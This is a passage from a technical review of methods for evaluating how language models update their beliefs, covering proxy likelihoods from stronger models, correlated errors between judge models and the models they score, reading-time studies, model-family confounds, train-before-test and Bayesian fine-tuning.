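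Akke and colleagues then followed five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as they chose chemistry and protein experiments over ten rounds. Another model read their reasoning and estimated their beliefs about which ingredients were best. All five models overreacted to new data, even after the correction for movement. That correction treats real swings back and forth as noise, so it is more likely to hide overreaction than to create a false appearance of it. The models also overreacted when the prompt disguised the chemistry as a search among unrelated everyday words, so overconfident chemical knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

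These results don't necessarily conflict with the entrenchment that He and colleagues found. Their models reasoned without new evidence, whereas Akke and colleagues gave models new data in each round. A model could become more entrenched in its opinion when it reasons without new evidence, and still give too much weight to the latest result when it receives new data.

An evaluator who can question the model directly can correct for noise in the reports more simply, by eliciting each belief twice in different words. In the regression, the updates come from one set of reports and the prior beliefs from the other, and the covariance between the two sets of prior reports replaces the variance in the denominator of the slope. To measure movement, the evaluator calculates each change once from each set and multiplies the two results instead of squaring one. The noise averages out if it is independent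 between the two sets, but an error that affects both wordings in the same way remains.

### What each standard requires

| Standard | What the evaluator needs | What it can show | How capability can still enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | A problem with known probabilities, and a prior stated in the prompt | How close the model gets to the correct answer | Better arithmetic, use of tools and handling of long prompts |
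| Outcomes | Many resolved questions, with beliefs from before and after the evidence | Whether the evidence made the model's forecasts more accurate | Better priors and more knowledge of what the evidence means |
| Information processing gap | The model's own prior, likelihoods and posterior | How far an update departs from the model's own likelihoods | Less noisy reports |
| Crowd forecasts | Dated forecasts from before and after the news | Whether the model moves as informed people do | More background knowledge, or training data that includes the crowd's reaction |
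| Martingale Score | Beliefs before and after an update on many questions, with a correction for noise | Whether the prior belief predicts the update | Less noisy reports and better-calibrated priors |
| Movement test | Beliefs over several steps on many questions, with a correction for noise | Whether beliefs swing more than the gain in certainty justifies | Less noisy reports and better-calibrated priors |

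## Using a stronger model in place of the true likelihood

When the evidence is ordinary text, such as a news report or a patient's account of a symptom, its true likelihoods are unknown, and the outcome may be years away. A strong language model will assign a probability to any text, so an evaluator might take likelihoods from the strongest model available and score other models by how closely their updates match the ones those likelihoods imply.

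A proxy likelihood is the probability a stronger model gives to the evidence when the prompt states a hypothesis. The evaluator records this probability for each of two hypotheses, then multiplies the tested model's prior odds by the ratio of the two probabilities to get a reference posterior.

*OPPO* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) uses a proxy of this kind in training to estimate which steps in a model's solution made a correct answer more likely. A larger model scores the solution twice, once with the correct answer in its prompt and once without, and the ratio of the two probabilities for each token counts as evidence of success. The true ratio would divide by the token's probability in failing solutions, but that can't be observed, so *OPPO* uses the probability without the answer instead. Suppose a token has a 20% probability in successful solutions and 10% in failing ones, and success and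 failure are equally likely. The true ratio is 2, but the token's probability without the answer is 15%, so even a perfect scorer would give 1.33. A proxy can therefore be wrong because of how the evaluator constructs it, as well as because of what the stronger model doesn't know.

### Better prediction can give a worse ratio

A model that predicts text better overall does not necessarily give a better likelihood ratio. In this invented example, two models assign a probability to the same piece of evidence:

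| | If A is true | If B is true | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for A from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 67% |
| Stronger model | 0.02 | 0.005 | 4 | 80% |
| Weaker model | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 | 67% |

The stronger model is exactly right under A and ties with the weaker model under B, so it is the better predictor. But the weaker model has the correct ratio, because it halves both probabilities and the two errors cancel. In logarithms,

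error in log ratio = error under A − error under B

Measures of text prediction penalise a model's errors under both hypotheses, whereas only the difference between those errors affects the likelihood ratio. Learning vocabulary and style that are equally common under both hypotheses can greatly improve a model's predictions but leaves the ratio unchanged.

Smaller errors help if everything else stays the same. But suppose the weaker model's log errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 under each hypothesis, and the errors under the two hypotheses have a correlation of 0.9. The error in its log ratio then has a standard deviation of only 0.31. If the stronger model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 but a correlation of 0.2, the error in its log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.51.

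Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, found the same problem in a system that weights statistical models by an estimate of how probable the data are under each one. Xu wrote one model in two mathematically equivalent ways, and one version got 6.1 times the weight of the other because the estimates were too low by different amounts. If the estimates had been too low by the same amount, the relative weights would not have changed. These errors come from a numerical approximation rather than a language model's beliefs, but they affect the comparison in the same way.

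Xu also uses a bound on the error in the posterior. If the log likelihood ratio is off by Δ, the posterior probability of either of two hypotheses is off by at most tanh(Δ/4), whatever the prior. When the ratio is off by a factor of 2, as in the table, the posterior is off by at most about 17 percentage points.

### Small errors accumulate

Evidence often comes in several pieces, and small errors in their likelihood ratios can add up. Suppose a model receives five independent items, each with a true likelihood ratio of 2. From even odds, the correct posterior odds are 2⁵, or 32:1, which is a probability of 97.0%. If the proxy gives each item a ratio of 1.5, the reference odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6:1, which is 88.4%. Measured against that reference, a model that correctly updates to 97.0% seems to overreact, while one that shares the proxy's error and stops at 88.4% gets a perfect score.

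Starting from even odds makes the discrepancy look small, because both probabilities end up close to 100%. If the hypothesis starts at odds of 1:16 (about 6%), the same five items should raise it to 67%, but the proxy raises it only to 32%. The evaluator would then conclude that a correct updater was wrong to believe the hypothesis.

The choice of score determines whether this error shows. In log odds, the correct updates are 1.71 times as large as the proxy's, however many items there are. A measure of distance penalises the correct updater for this, but a correlation such as the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient does not, because it ignores the overall size of the updates. A correlation does penalise the correct updater if the proxy's errors vary from item to item, as they would if the proxy gave some items a ratio of 4 and others 1.5 when all had a true ratio of 2.

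### Models that resemble the proxy score better

If the proxy's errors were unrelated to those of the tested models, they would make every model look worse by about the same amount and leave the ranking mostly intact. The larger danger is that some tested models share the proxy's errors. If both kinds of error average zero, the expected squared distance between a tested model's log update and the proxy's is

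proxy error variance + model error variance − 2 × covariance of the two errors

Suppose the proxy's error variance is 1. An unrelated model has an error variance of 0.5 and errors uncorrelated with the proxy's, so its distance from the proxy is 1.5. A related model has an error variance of 1, but its errors correlate with the proxy's at 0.6, so its distance is 0.8. The related model scores better although its updates are further from the truth.

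Models can come to share errors because their developers trained them on similar data, built them on the same base model, or trained one on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a way to measure this resemblance. Simple agreement won't do, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

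CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the same quantity for two independent models that give the correct option the same average probabilities as the real models and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models give the correct option an average of 60% on four-option questions. Independent models would both choose the correct option 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and the same wrong option 0.4 × 0.4 / 3 = 5.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 41.3%. If observed agreement is 55%, CAPA is (0.55 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413), or 0.23. A CAPA of zero means that the models agree no more often than independent models with the same accuracy would.

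Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions. The judges had no answer key, so they relied on their own knowledge. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity, as measured by CAPA. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama 3.1 70B got 51%.

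Part of the 0.84 correlation must come from accuracy, since more accurate models both resemble a good judge more closely and deserve higher scores. After adjustment for multiple-choice accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were still significant for all nine judges. Multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of the quality of the free-text answers, so the adjusted correlations may still partly reflect real skill. Goel and colleagues say they haven't established causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

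*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied a much larger set of models and found that they often make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging marks the mistake as correct. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly ones from the same developer. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge whose own answer is wrong marks the right answer as wrong.

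These experiments tested judgments of right and wrong, not likelihoods, so the size of the bias may differ for proxy likelihoods, but the mechanism should be the same. If the proxy and a tested model learned from the same text that a symptom is typical of a disease when it isn't, both will overstate the likelihood ratio, and the tested model's updating will look good because it shares the proxy's mistake.

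### Reading times as a test of the idea

Psychologists who study reading have used language models as stand-ins for human expectations for years. They measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives it. People generally spend longer on words with higher surprisal, so psychologists can check a stand-in by how well it predicts reading times.

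In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) compared 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used English reading times from 181 people reading stories and 10 people reading newspaper editorials. For each of these two datasets, they measured how much each model's surprisal improved a statistical prediction of reading times that already included features such as word length. Within every family, the larger models predicted the text better but the reading times worse.

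Oh and Schuler traced much of the problem to nouns, adjectives and names. The larger models had been trained on so much text that they underestimated how surprising these words were to human readers, and so predicted reading times that were too short.

Another explanation, from Michaelov and Levy's *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), is that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the previous one. Readers usually move on from a word within 250 milliseconds, probably before they have fully worked out what the preceding words mean together. The Pythia models' predictions generally fitted reading times best at the point in training when they most resembled these statistics. Further training made the models better at predicting text but worse at predicting reading times.

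However, larger models are not always worse. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models of five sizes on the same Chinese text and tested them on three sets of reading times. The table shows how much each model's surprisal improved the prediction of total reading time (higher is better). The data sets differ in size, so figures are comparable only within a row.

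| Text | 14M parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The largest model was the best stand-in for readers on the novel but by far the worst on the encyclopedia-style passages. An evaluator who wants a proxy for human expectations therefore can't assume that either a larger or a smaller model will be better, and has to test the candidates on the kind of text the study will use.

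Reading times test the probabilities a model assigns to single words, not the ratio of those probabilities under two hypotheses. If a large model assigns a name too high a probability under both hypotheses, the errors may cancel in the ratio. They won't cancel if the model has memorised a link between the name and only one hypothesis, and the evidence that separates two hypotheses often consists of such names and nouns.

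### Text, people and the world

A proxy likelihood can stand for at least three things: how often a text occurs, how strongly people expect it, or how often the event it describes happens. The reading-time results show that a text's frequency can diverge from people's expectations as models improve. Its frequency can also diverge from how often the event happens.

Suppose 80% of people with flu have a cough, against 40% of people with an allergy. When they write to a doctor, only a quarter of the flu patients who cough mention it, because their fever bothers them more, while half of the coughing allergy patients do. The cough then appears in 20% of the messages from each group. A perfect model of these messages would give a likelihood ratio of 1, although coughs are twice as common with flu. In general,

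ratio in text = ratio in the world × ratio of how often people mention it

The correct ratio depends on what the evidence is. If the doctor knows only that the patient's message mentions a cough, the correct ratio is 1. If the doctor asks every patient about coughing and this one says yes, it is 2. People may expect a ratio different from both. For example, most readers might think of a cough as a typical sign of flu and guess 4.

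Whether the stronger model is a base model or was trained to answer questions also matters. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes the probability that a text continues in a certain way, the probability that a model should give a certain response, and the probability of an event. As in the coin-flip task, a model trained to answer questions may give its best guess a higher probability than the guess's chance of being right. The strongest available models have usually been trained this way, so their token probabilities may not match any of these three probabilities. A base model is a more natural source for the probability of a text continuation. To estimate the probability of an event, the evaluator can ask a model to state a number, although the answer will depend on the elicitation format.

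Researchers who use a stronger model in place of the true likelihood should specify whether it represents text frequencies, human expectations, or real-world frequencies, because each supports a different conclusion. Agreement with text frequencies is evidence that the tested model has learned the statistics of text, and agreement with human expectations is evidence that it reacts as people do. Showing that the tested model's posteriors are correct requires a good estimate of how often things happen in the world.

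### What happened when forecasters used model likelihoods

Forecasting offers a more direct test, because the outcomes eventually show whether the likelihoods were any good. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* compared two ways of updating on the same search results for 80 questions. In one, a language model read the evidence and stated a new probability. In the other, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the evidence would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. The log likelihood ratio for each item was

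log [(rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)]

and Bayes' rule did the rest. Ratings of 8 and 4, for example, give a ratio of 8.5/4.5, or 1.89.

The explicit method needed heavy tempering, the correction described earlier that raises each likelihood ratio to a power below 1. The best version used a power of 0.35, which shrinks a ratio of 1.89 to 1.25. Its Brier score was about 0.117, compared with 0.136 for the starting probabilities alone and 0.088 for the model's direct updates. For the version that rated each unsummarised search result given all the earlier ones, the best power was zero, meaning the forecasts were most accurate with the likelihoods ignored. Asking a model directly for the log ratio was even worse and often gave the wrong sign.

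The explicit method lost even though the comparison favoured it, since the power was chosen on the same questions used to score the method. Eighty questions are too few to estimate the difference precisely, and there may be better ways to elicit likelihoods. But an evaluator who had used these likelihoods as the reference would have marked the more accurate forecasts as errors.

*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) uses even stronger tempering. A model scores how well each thing an opponent says fits six possible orderings of the opponent's priorities. The method divides the scores by a temperature of 25 and limits the results to between −3 and 3. If the raw scores are log probabilities, a difference of 25 between two orderings corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 72 billion, which the temperature reduces to about 2.7. The paper doesn't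 claim that the adjusted scores are calibrated likelihoods.

Tempering can correct ratios when every one is too extreme, but it can't correct their relative sizes. If a proxy gives 4 and 2 for two items that both have a true ratio of 2, a power of 0.5 corrects the first but lowers the second to 1.41. Tempering also can't turn evidence against a hypothesis into evidence for it. The right power may be above 1, as in the five-item example, where turning 1.5 into 2 would take a power of 1.71. The evaluator can find the right power only by comparing the proxy with outcomes or known likelihoods.

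### How much labelling a judge can save

An evaluator might try to correct a proxy's bias with a small set of trusted labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how much this approach can reduce the number of trusted labels needed when a judge model marks another model's answers as right or wrong.

The standard correction is called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a judge marks 10,000 answers and accepts 80% of them. People then check another 200 answers that the judge has also marked, and find that its acceptance rate on these was six percentage points too high, so the corrected accuracy is 74%. This estimate is unbiased, but its precision depends mainly on the 200 checked answers, because they determine the size of the correction.

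Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method of this general kind can make the labelled sample worth more than

1 / (1 − r²)

times its actual size, where r is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. They then prove that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the tested model's answers are. The factor is then at most 2, so the 200 checked answers can be worth no more than 400, however many answers the judge marks. In their experiments on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the gain was often well below this limit. With right-or-wrong marks, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

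The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, because a judge can then be right more often than the tested model. The limit also rises when the judge is clearly better than that model. In a version of the theorem that lets the judge give probabilities instead of firm marks, the limit is 4 for a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model.

Without correction, a judge weaker than the models it scores can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model X gets the same 80 right and five more, and model Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks answers correct when they match its own. X shares 80 right answers and 15 wrong ones with the judge, so it scores 95. Y shares the same 80 right answers but only five wrong ones, so it scores 85. Their true scores are 85 for X and 95 for Y.

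These results apply directly to a test of updating if the evaluator marks each update as acceptable or not. For a numerical score, such as the distance from the correct posterior, the gain from prediction-powered inference depends on r in the same way, but the proof that r² can't exceed 0.5 no longer applies. The practical difficulty is greatest for the newest models, because an evaluator testing the strongest model available has no stronger model to use as a proxy.

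### Checking a proxy before relying on it

The evaluator should first test the proxy on problems with known likelihoods, such as the invented worlds described earlier, written in language as close as possible to the real test. Plotting the proxy's log ratios against the true ones shows whether it is consistently too cautious or too extreme. A proxy that gave 1.5 whenever the true ratio was 2, and was equally cautious about other evidence, would have a slope of 0.58. The evaluator should also run the tested models on these problems and check whether their errors correlate with the proxy's, because that correlation distorts rankings. A proxy that fails when the prompt supplies the probabilities is unlikely to do better without them, though good results on invented problems don't guarantee good likelihoods for ordinary text.

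Using proxies from several model families reduces the influence of any one model's peculiarities and shows how uncertain the likelihoods are. *BALAR* (2026) has models label evidence as likely, neutral or unlikely under each hypothesis. When Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-5-nano labelled the same medical cases, they agreed on only 44% of the labels for one type of likelihood and 50% for another.

Averaging several proxies helps less if they share errors. Compared with using one proxy, averaging four with independent errors would cut the error variance by 75%. If their errors correlate at 0.6, the cut is only 30%, and adding more proxies can never raise it above 40%. Shared errors are common even between unrelated models. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, even when they came from different developers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric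 Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across vendors and across two different kinds of judge. Agreement among strong proxies is therefore only modest evidence that they are right.

A proxy should not be related to any tested model. The two should not share a developer or a base model, and neither should have helped train the other. Public information isn't enough to identify every related pair. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Calculating CAPA for every pair of proxy and tested model, on multiple-choice questions with known answers, would expose a case like this.

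The evaluator should then report how far the ranking moves when the proxy or the wording changes. If the larger model comes out ahead under proxies from five families and behind under a sixth, readers need to know which family the sixth is from and whether that proxy resembles the smaller model. For wording, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) measures how much a judge's scores move when the answers it sees are reformatted or paraphrased, then adjusts the scores so that such changes rarely matter. The adjusted scores still had correlations of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. This tests stability rather than accuracy, since a judge with a consistent bias could pass.

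Of these safeguards, only a labelled sample compares the proxy with the truth on the actual test material. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons alone can't separate the quality of the answers from the judge's bias about presentation, but that a few trusted labels can test an assumption about that bias. For likelihoods, a label could be the eventual outcome or a count from real cases. Counts need to be fairly large to give a precise ratio. If a symptom appears in 40 of 200 patients with one disease and 20 of 200 with another, the estimated ratio is 2, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.3.

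Each tested model needs its own labelled cases, because the proxy's errors may favour some models over others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models through a judge is more fragile than scoring one model, since a correction that works for one may not work for another. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a tool that doesn't report corrected results from fewer than 15 labelled items, because with so few the correction can do worse than the labels alone. Fifteen is a bare minimum, and separating two similar models will usually take hundreds. If the proxy is no better than the models it scores, using it helps at most as much as doubling the number of labels, so an evaluator comparing only two or three models may do better to label more cases and leave the proxy out.

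## Comparing model families and changing one model at a time

A proxy can favour models from its own family. Families also differ in ways that affect calibration and updating scores even without a proxy, so a comparison across developers measures more than size or capability.

### What differs between families besides size

Each developer chooses its own training text, so one family may have been trained on more material about a test's subject than another, or even on the test questions. Outsiders often can't check this. Zhang et al., in *Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, looked at 30 models and found that the developers of only nine had released the training data or published figures for its overlap with test sets.

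Training can also prepare a model for a test without including any of the test's questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, then trains a classifier to score the rest of the collection. Training on the highest-scoring documents gives a model extra preparation for those benchmarks.

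Tokenisation alone, the way a model splits text into tokens, can change a confidence score. Some studies measure confidence as the average log probability of an answer's tokens. Suppose two models give the answer "Canberra" a probability of 25%. One treats it as a single token, so its average corresponds to 25%. The other splits it into two tokens with a probability of 50% each, so its average corresponds to 50% and it seems twice as confident. Multiplying the token probabilities, as Imran and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

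Post-training, the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, also affects calibration. Ren and colleagues found that RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. Comparing one family's base models with another's chat models would partly measure this difference.

The answer format can also distort comparisons, both within and between model families. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found that more demanding formats lowered scores most for models with fewer parameters or less training. Asking a model to write down a probability likely demands more of it than reading its token probabilities does, so a small model might update sensibly but report the result badly.

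### How pooling misleads

Suppose family A has three models with accuracies of 40%, 45% and 50%, all with an ECE of 0.30. Family B has three models with accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80%, all with an ECE of 0.10. Across all six models, the correlation between accuracy and ECE is −0.96, and ECE falls by 0.06 on the fitted line for every ten percentage points of accuracy. Within each family, however, accuracy rises by ten points and ECE stays the same. Family B is better calibrated for a reason that may be unrelated to accuracy, such as lighter post-training.

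Pooling can also hide a relationship. Suppose family C has accuracies of 40%, 50% and 60% and ECEs of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, while family D has accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and ECEs of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. More accurate models are better calibrated within each family, where the correlation between accuracy and ECE is −1. The pooled correlation is +0.2 because D is both more accurate and more overconfident than C.

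The correlation of 0.906 that Imran and colleagues found between model size and the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) also came from pooled families, but the trend is about as steep within each family. Their published figures for a smaller and a larger model in each of the five families imply that BCC rises by 0.10 to 0.12 for a tenfold increase in parameters. Fitting one line to the same ten models gives 0.12. So differences between families didn't create the trend, although other explanations, such as less noise and more knowledge, remain possible.

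Family still made a difference at a given size. The Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters had a BCC of 0.658, compared with 0.595 for the GPT-2 model with 1.6 billion. At the rate seen within families, GPT-2 would need to be about four times as large to close that gap.

### Comparing like with like

The simplest remedy is a size ladder, a set of models from one family that differ in size and as little else as possible. Pythia is a good example because its developers trained every size on the same data in the same order. Other ladders are less controlled. The Llama models in the BCC study, for instance, differ in version as well as size, since one is from Llama 3.2 and the other from Llama 3.1.

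With several ladders, the evaluator can fit a regression that gives each family its own constant:

ECE = family constant + slope × accuracy + error

For families A and B, the constants are 0.30 and 0.10 and the slope is zero, which is correct. Each constant absorbs whatever all the models in a family share, but not differences within the family, such as extra tuning for the largest model. A family with only one model doesn't help estimate the slope, because its constant can always fit that model exactly.

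The evaluator also has to decide how large the sample really is. Models from one family tend to resemble one another, so 30 models may carry much less information than 30 independent ones. If n models come in families of m, and scores within a family have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size for an average is

n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With six families of five models and a within-family correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 30/4.2, or about seven. If a claim concerns something that varies only between families, such as a developer's post-training method, the evaluator should treat the families as the sample. For a trend within families, the evaluator can count the families that show it. BCC rose with size in all five pairs, which would happen about 3% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely.

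### Controlling for general capability

Another option is to compare models with the same general capability. Ren and colleagues built a capability score from 12 benchmarks. They rescaled the models' scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then took the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of those scores that varies most from model to model. It explained about 71% of the variance among chat models. Qwen 1.5 0.5B had a capability score of −7.56, and Mixtral 8x22B had a score of 4.85.

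An evaluator who adds this capability score to a regression should calculate it without the benchmark used to measure calibration. Two models with the same score may still differ in accuracy on that benchmark, so the arithmetic effect of accuracy remains. Holding general capability fixed, like holding accuracy equal, can remove part of a real reasoning advantage.

A regression can't reliably separate the effects of capability and calibration when the two hardly vary separately. In the study by Ren and colleagues, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so accuracy explains about 91% of their variance, leaving only 9% for comparing equally accurate models. If measurement noise makes up 5% of the total variance, more than half of that remainder is noise. More questions would reduce the noise, but the data would still contain few capable models with bad scores or weak models with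 good ones. Estimating the effect of changing only capability or only calibration would therefore depend on assuming that the linear trend continues where there are no models.

An experiment can produce the missing combinations. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) shows the difference this can make for models trained on artificial languages. When the researchers sorted existing training texts by how often a feature occurred, learning seemed to get better and then worse, or the reverse, at low counts. This pattern arose because sorting had also selected for other features of the texts, and it disappeared when the researchers generated texts with a preset number of occurrences.

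### Giving every model the same practice

Model families differ in how much training they have had on the test task, and an evaluator can reduce this difference experimentally. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proposed giving every model the same training on the task before testing it, an approach now called train-before-test.

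They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare newer and older models trained with equal computing power, they fitted

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log compute − threshold) + θ × newer + error

where "newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest. The average lead of the newer models, θ, was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They treated each family as a group when calculating the uncertainty.

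They then fine-tuned every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both leads fell to half a percentage point and were no longer statistically significant. Older models improved much more from this training than newer ones did, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar material.

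Two other experiments support this explanation. Fine-tuning older models raised their scores 9 and 22 points above those of unmodified copies, similar to the newer models' leads, and these gains vanished after both groups received practice training. The researchers also tested models on two more benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in two formats. When they scored each possible answer by the probability the model gave its text, newer models had no lead. When they listed the options and asked the model to pick one, newer models led by 11 or 12 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice.

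Practice also changed how the families compared. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model performed at chance, where calibration scores mean little. Afterwards, all three families improved with computing power in much the same way.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured how well two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after practice, which means that agreement rose from about 76% of model pairs to about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

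In the follow-up, the first principal component explained 70% of the variance before practice and 86% after it (93% for the Qwen models alone). Some of a model family's apparent strength in one subject may therefore come from practice on that subject's tests. Capability scores built from unadjusted benchmarks include the same effect.

As a further check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text written in 2025, after the models' release. They counted bits per byte so that different tokenisers didn't affect the comparison. For base models, rankings on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average τ of 0.78), which makes it less likely that the fine-tuning itself created the new rankings. For models already tuned to follow instructions, τ was only 0.51.

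### Why a later version used reinforcement learning

Supervised practice needs suitable training material, which many benchmarks lack. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) also found that the choice of material can change the result. They fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on the source.

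Their alternative uses reinforcement learning. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers the test questions many times without seeing the correct answers, and gets a reward whenever a response matches its own most common answer. To check that this didn't just fit the model to particular questions, they trained the models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The models did almost equally well on both.

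They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions that other researchers had tuned for reasoning. The tuned versions led by an average of 27 percentage points before practice, but this lead almost disappeared afterward. Versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept a consistent advantage. The figures from before practice came from other papers, so differences in testing conditions may explain part of the original gap.

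The method takes fewer resources than supervised practice. In one example, it required 6.6 times the resources of ordinary testing, while supervised practice required 32 times. It doesn't suit tasks such as programming, where two correct answers may look quite different.

Rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer would also prepare it poorly for a calibration test, because the reward pushes agreement among samples towards 100%, whether or not the answer is right. In one of the researchers' experiments, a model that skipped the initial question with a known answer learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses to medical cases, and was right 25% of the time. An evaluator who measured confidence by agreement among samples would find extreme overconfidence that the training had caused.

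Supervised practice has a milder version of this problem. Fine-tuning on correct answers normally uses cross-entropy, a proper loss, so it may improve calibration on the test task as well as accuracy. Two families with the same calibration error after practice may therefore have differed before it. These studies mainly measured accuracy, so it is still unclear how practice affects comparisons of calibration or updating. An evaluator could use practice questions that teach the answer format on unrelated subjects, and report confidence scores from before and after practice.

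Train-before-test compares what models could do after the same fine-tuning. Someone choosing a model to use without fine-tuning needs the ordinary scores. Many commercial models also can't easily be compared using train-before-test, because their developers limit fine-tuning by outsiders.

### The same model with two kinds of training

An experimenter can change one thing about a single model instead of making different models more alike. For example, they can turn on a thinking mode or give the model a code interpreter. Varying what the model learns from tests more directly how it learns to handle evidence.

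*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Gemma 2 9B that an earlier project had fine-tuned to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user preferred. The model isn't shown the user's preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, which stay the same in every round.

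An ideal Bayesian can solve this task exactly by giving a probability to every possible set of preferences, updating those probabilities after each choice, and recommending the flight with the highest expected value to the user. By the fifth round, it picks the user's favourite 81% of the time. One version of Gemma learned from this Bayesian's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and the other learned from the users' true choices.

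On new conversations, the Bayesian-trained model agreed with the ideal Bayesian 84% of the time and the answer-trained model 69%. The original Gemma was close to chance, which is 33%. The Bayesian-trained model was also better at predicting what users chose, although the answer-trained model had been trained to predict those choices.

The likely reason is that true answers are noisier training data. Suppose the evidence gives one flight a 60% chance of being the user's favourite. The Bayesian model always recommends that flight, but the true answer is a different flight 40% of the time. With enough examples, a model could learn the same best guess from either the true answers or the Bayesian model's recommendations. The experiment doesn't show whether more true answers would have closed the gap.

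### From behaviour to computation

Agreement with a Bayesian doesn't prove that a model reasons like one. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore set four increasingly demanding requirements. The model should act like the Bayesian, represent the right beliefs internally, use those beliefs when it chooses, and convert them into choices as the theory prescribes. These are the main results for Gemma:

| | Bayesian-trained | Answer-trained |
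|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ideal Bayesian | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Error in internal beliefs (KL divergence, lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Response to an implanted belief (0.5 = no response) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when an exact rule uses the internal beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

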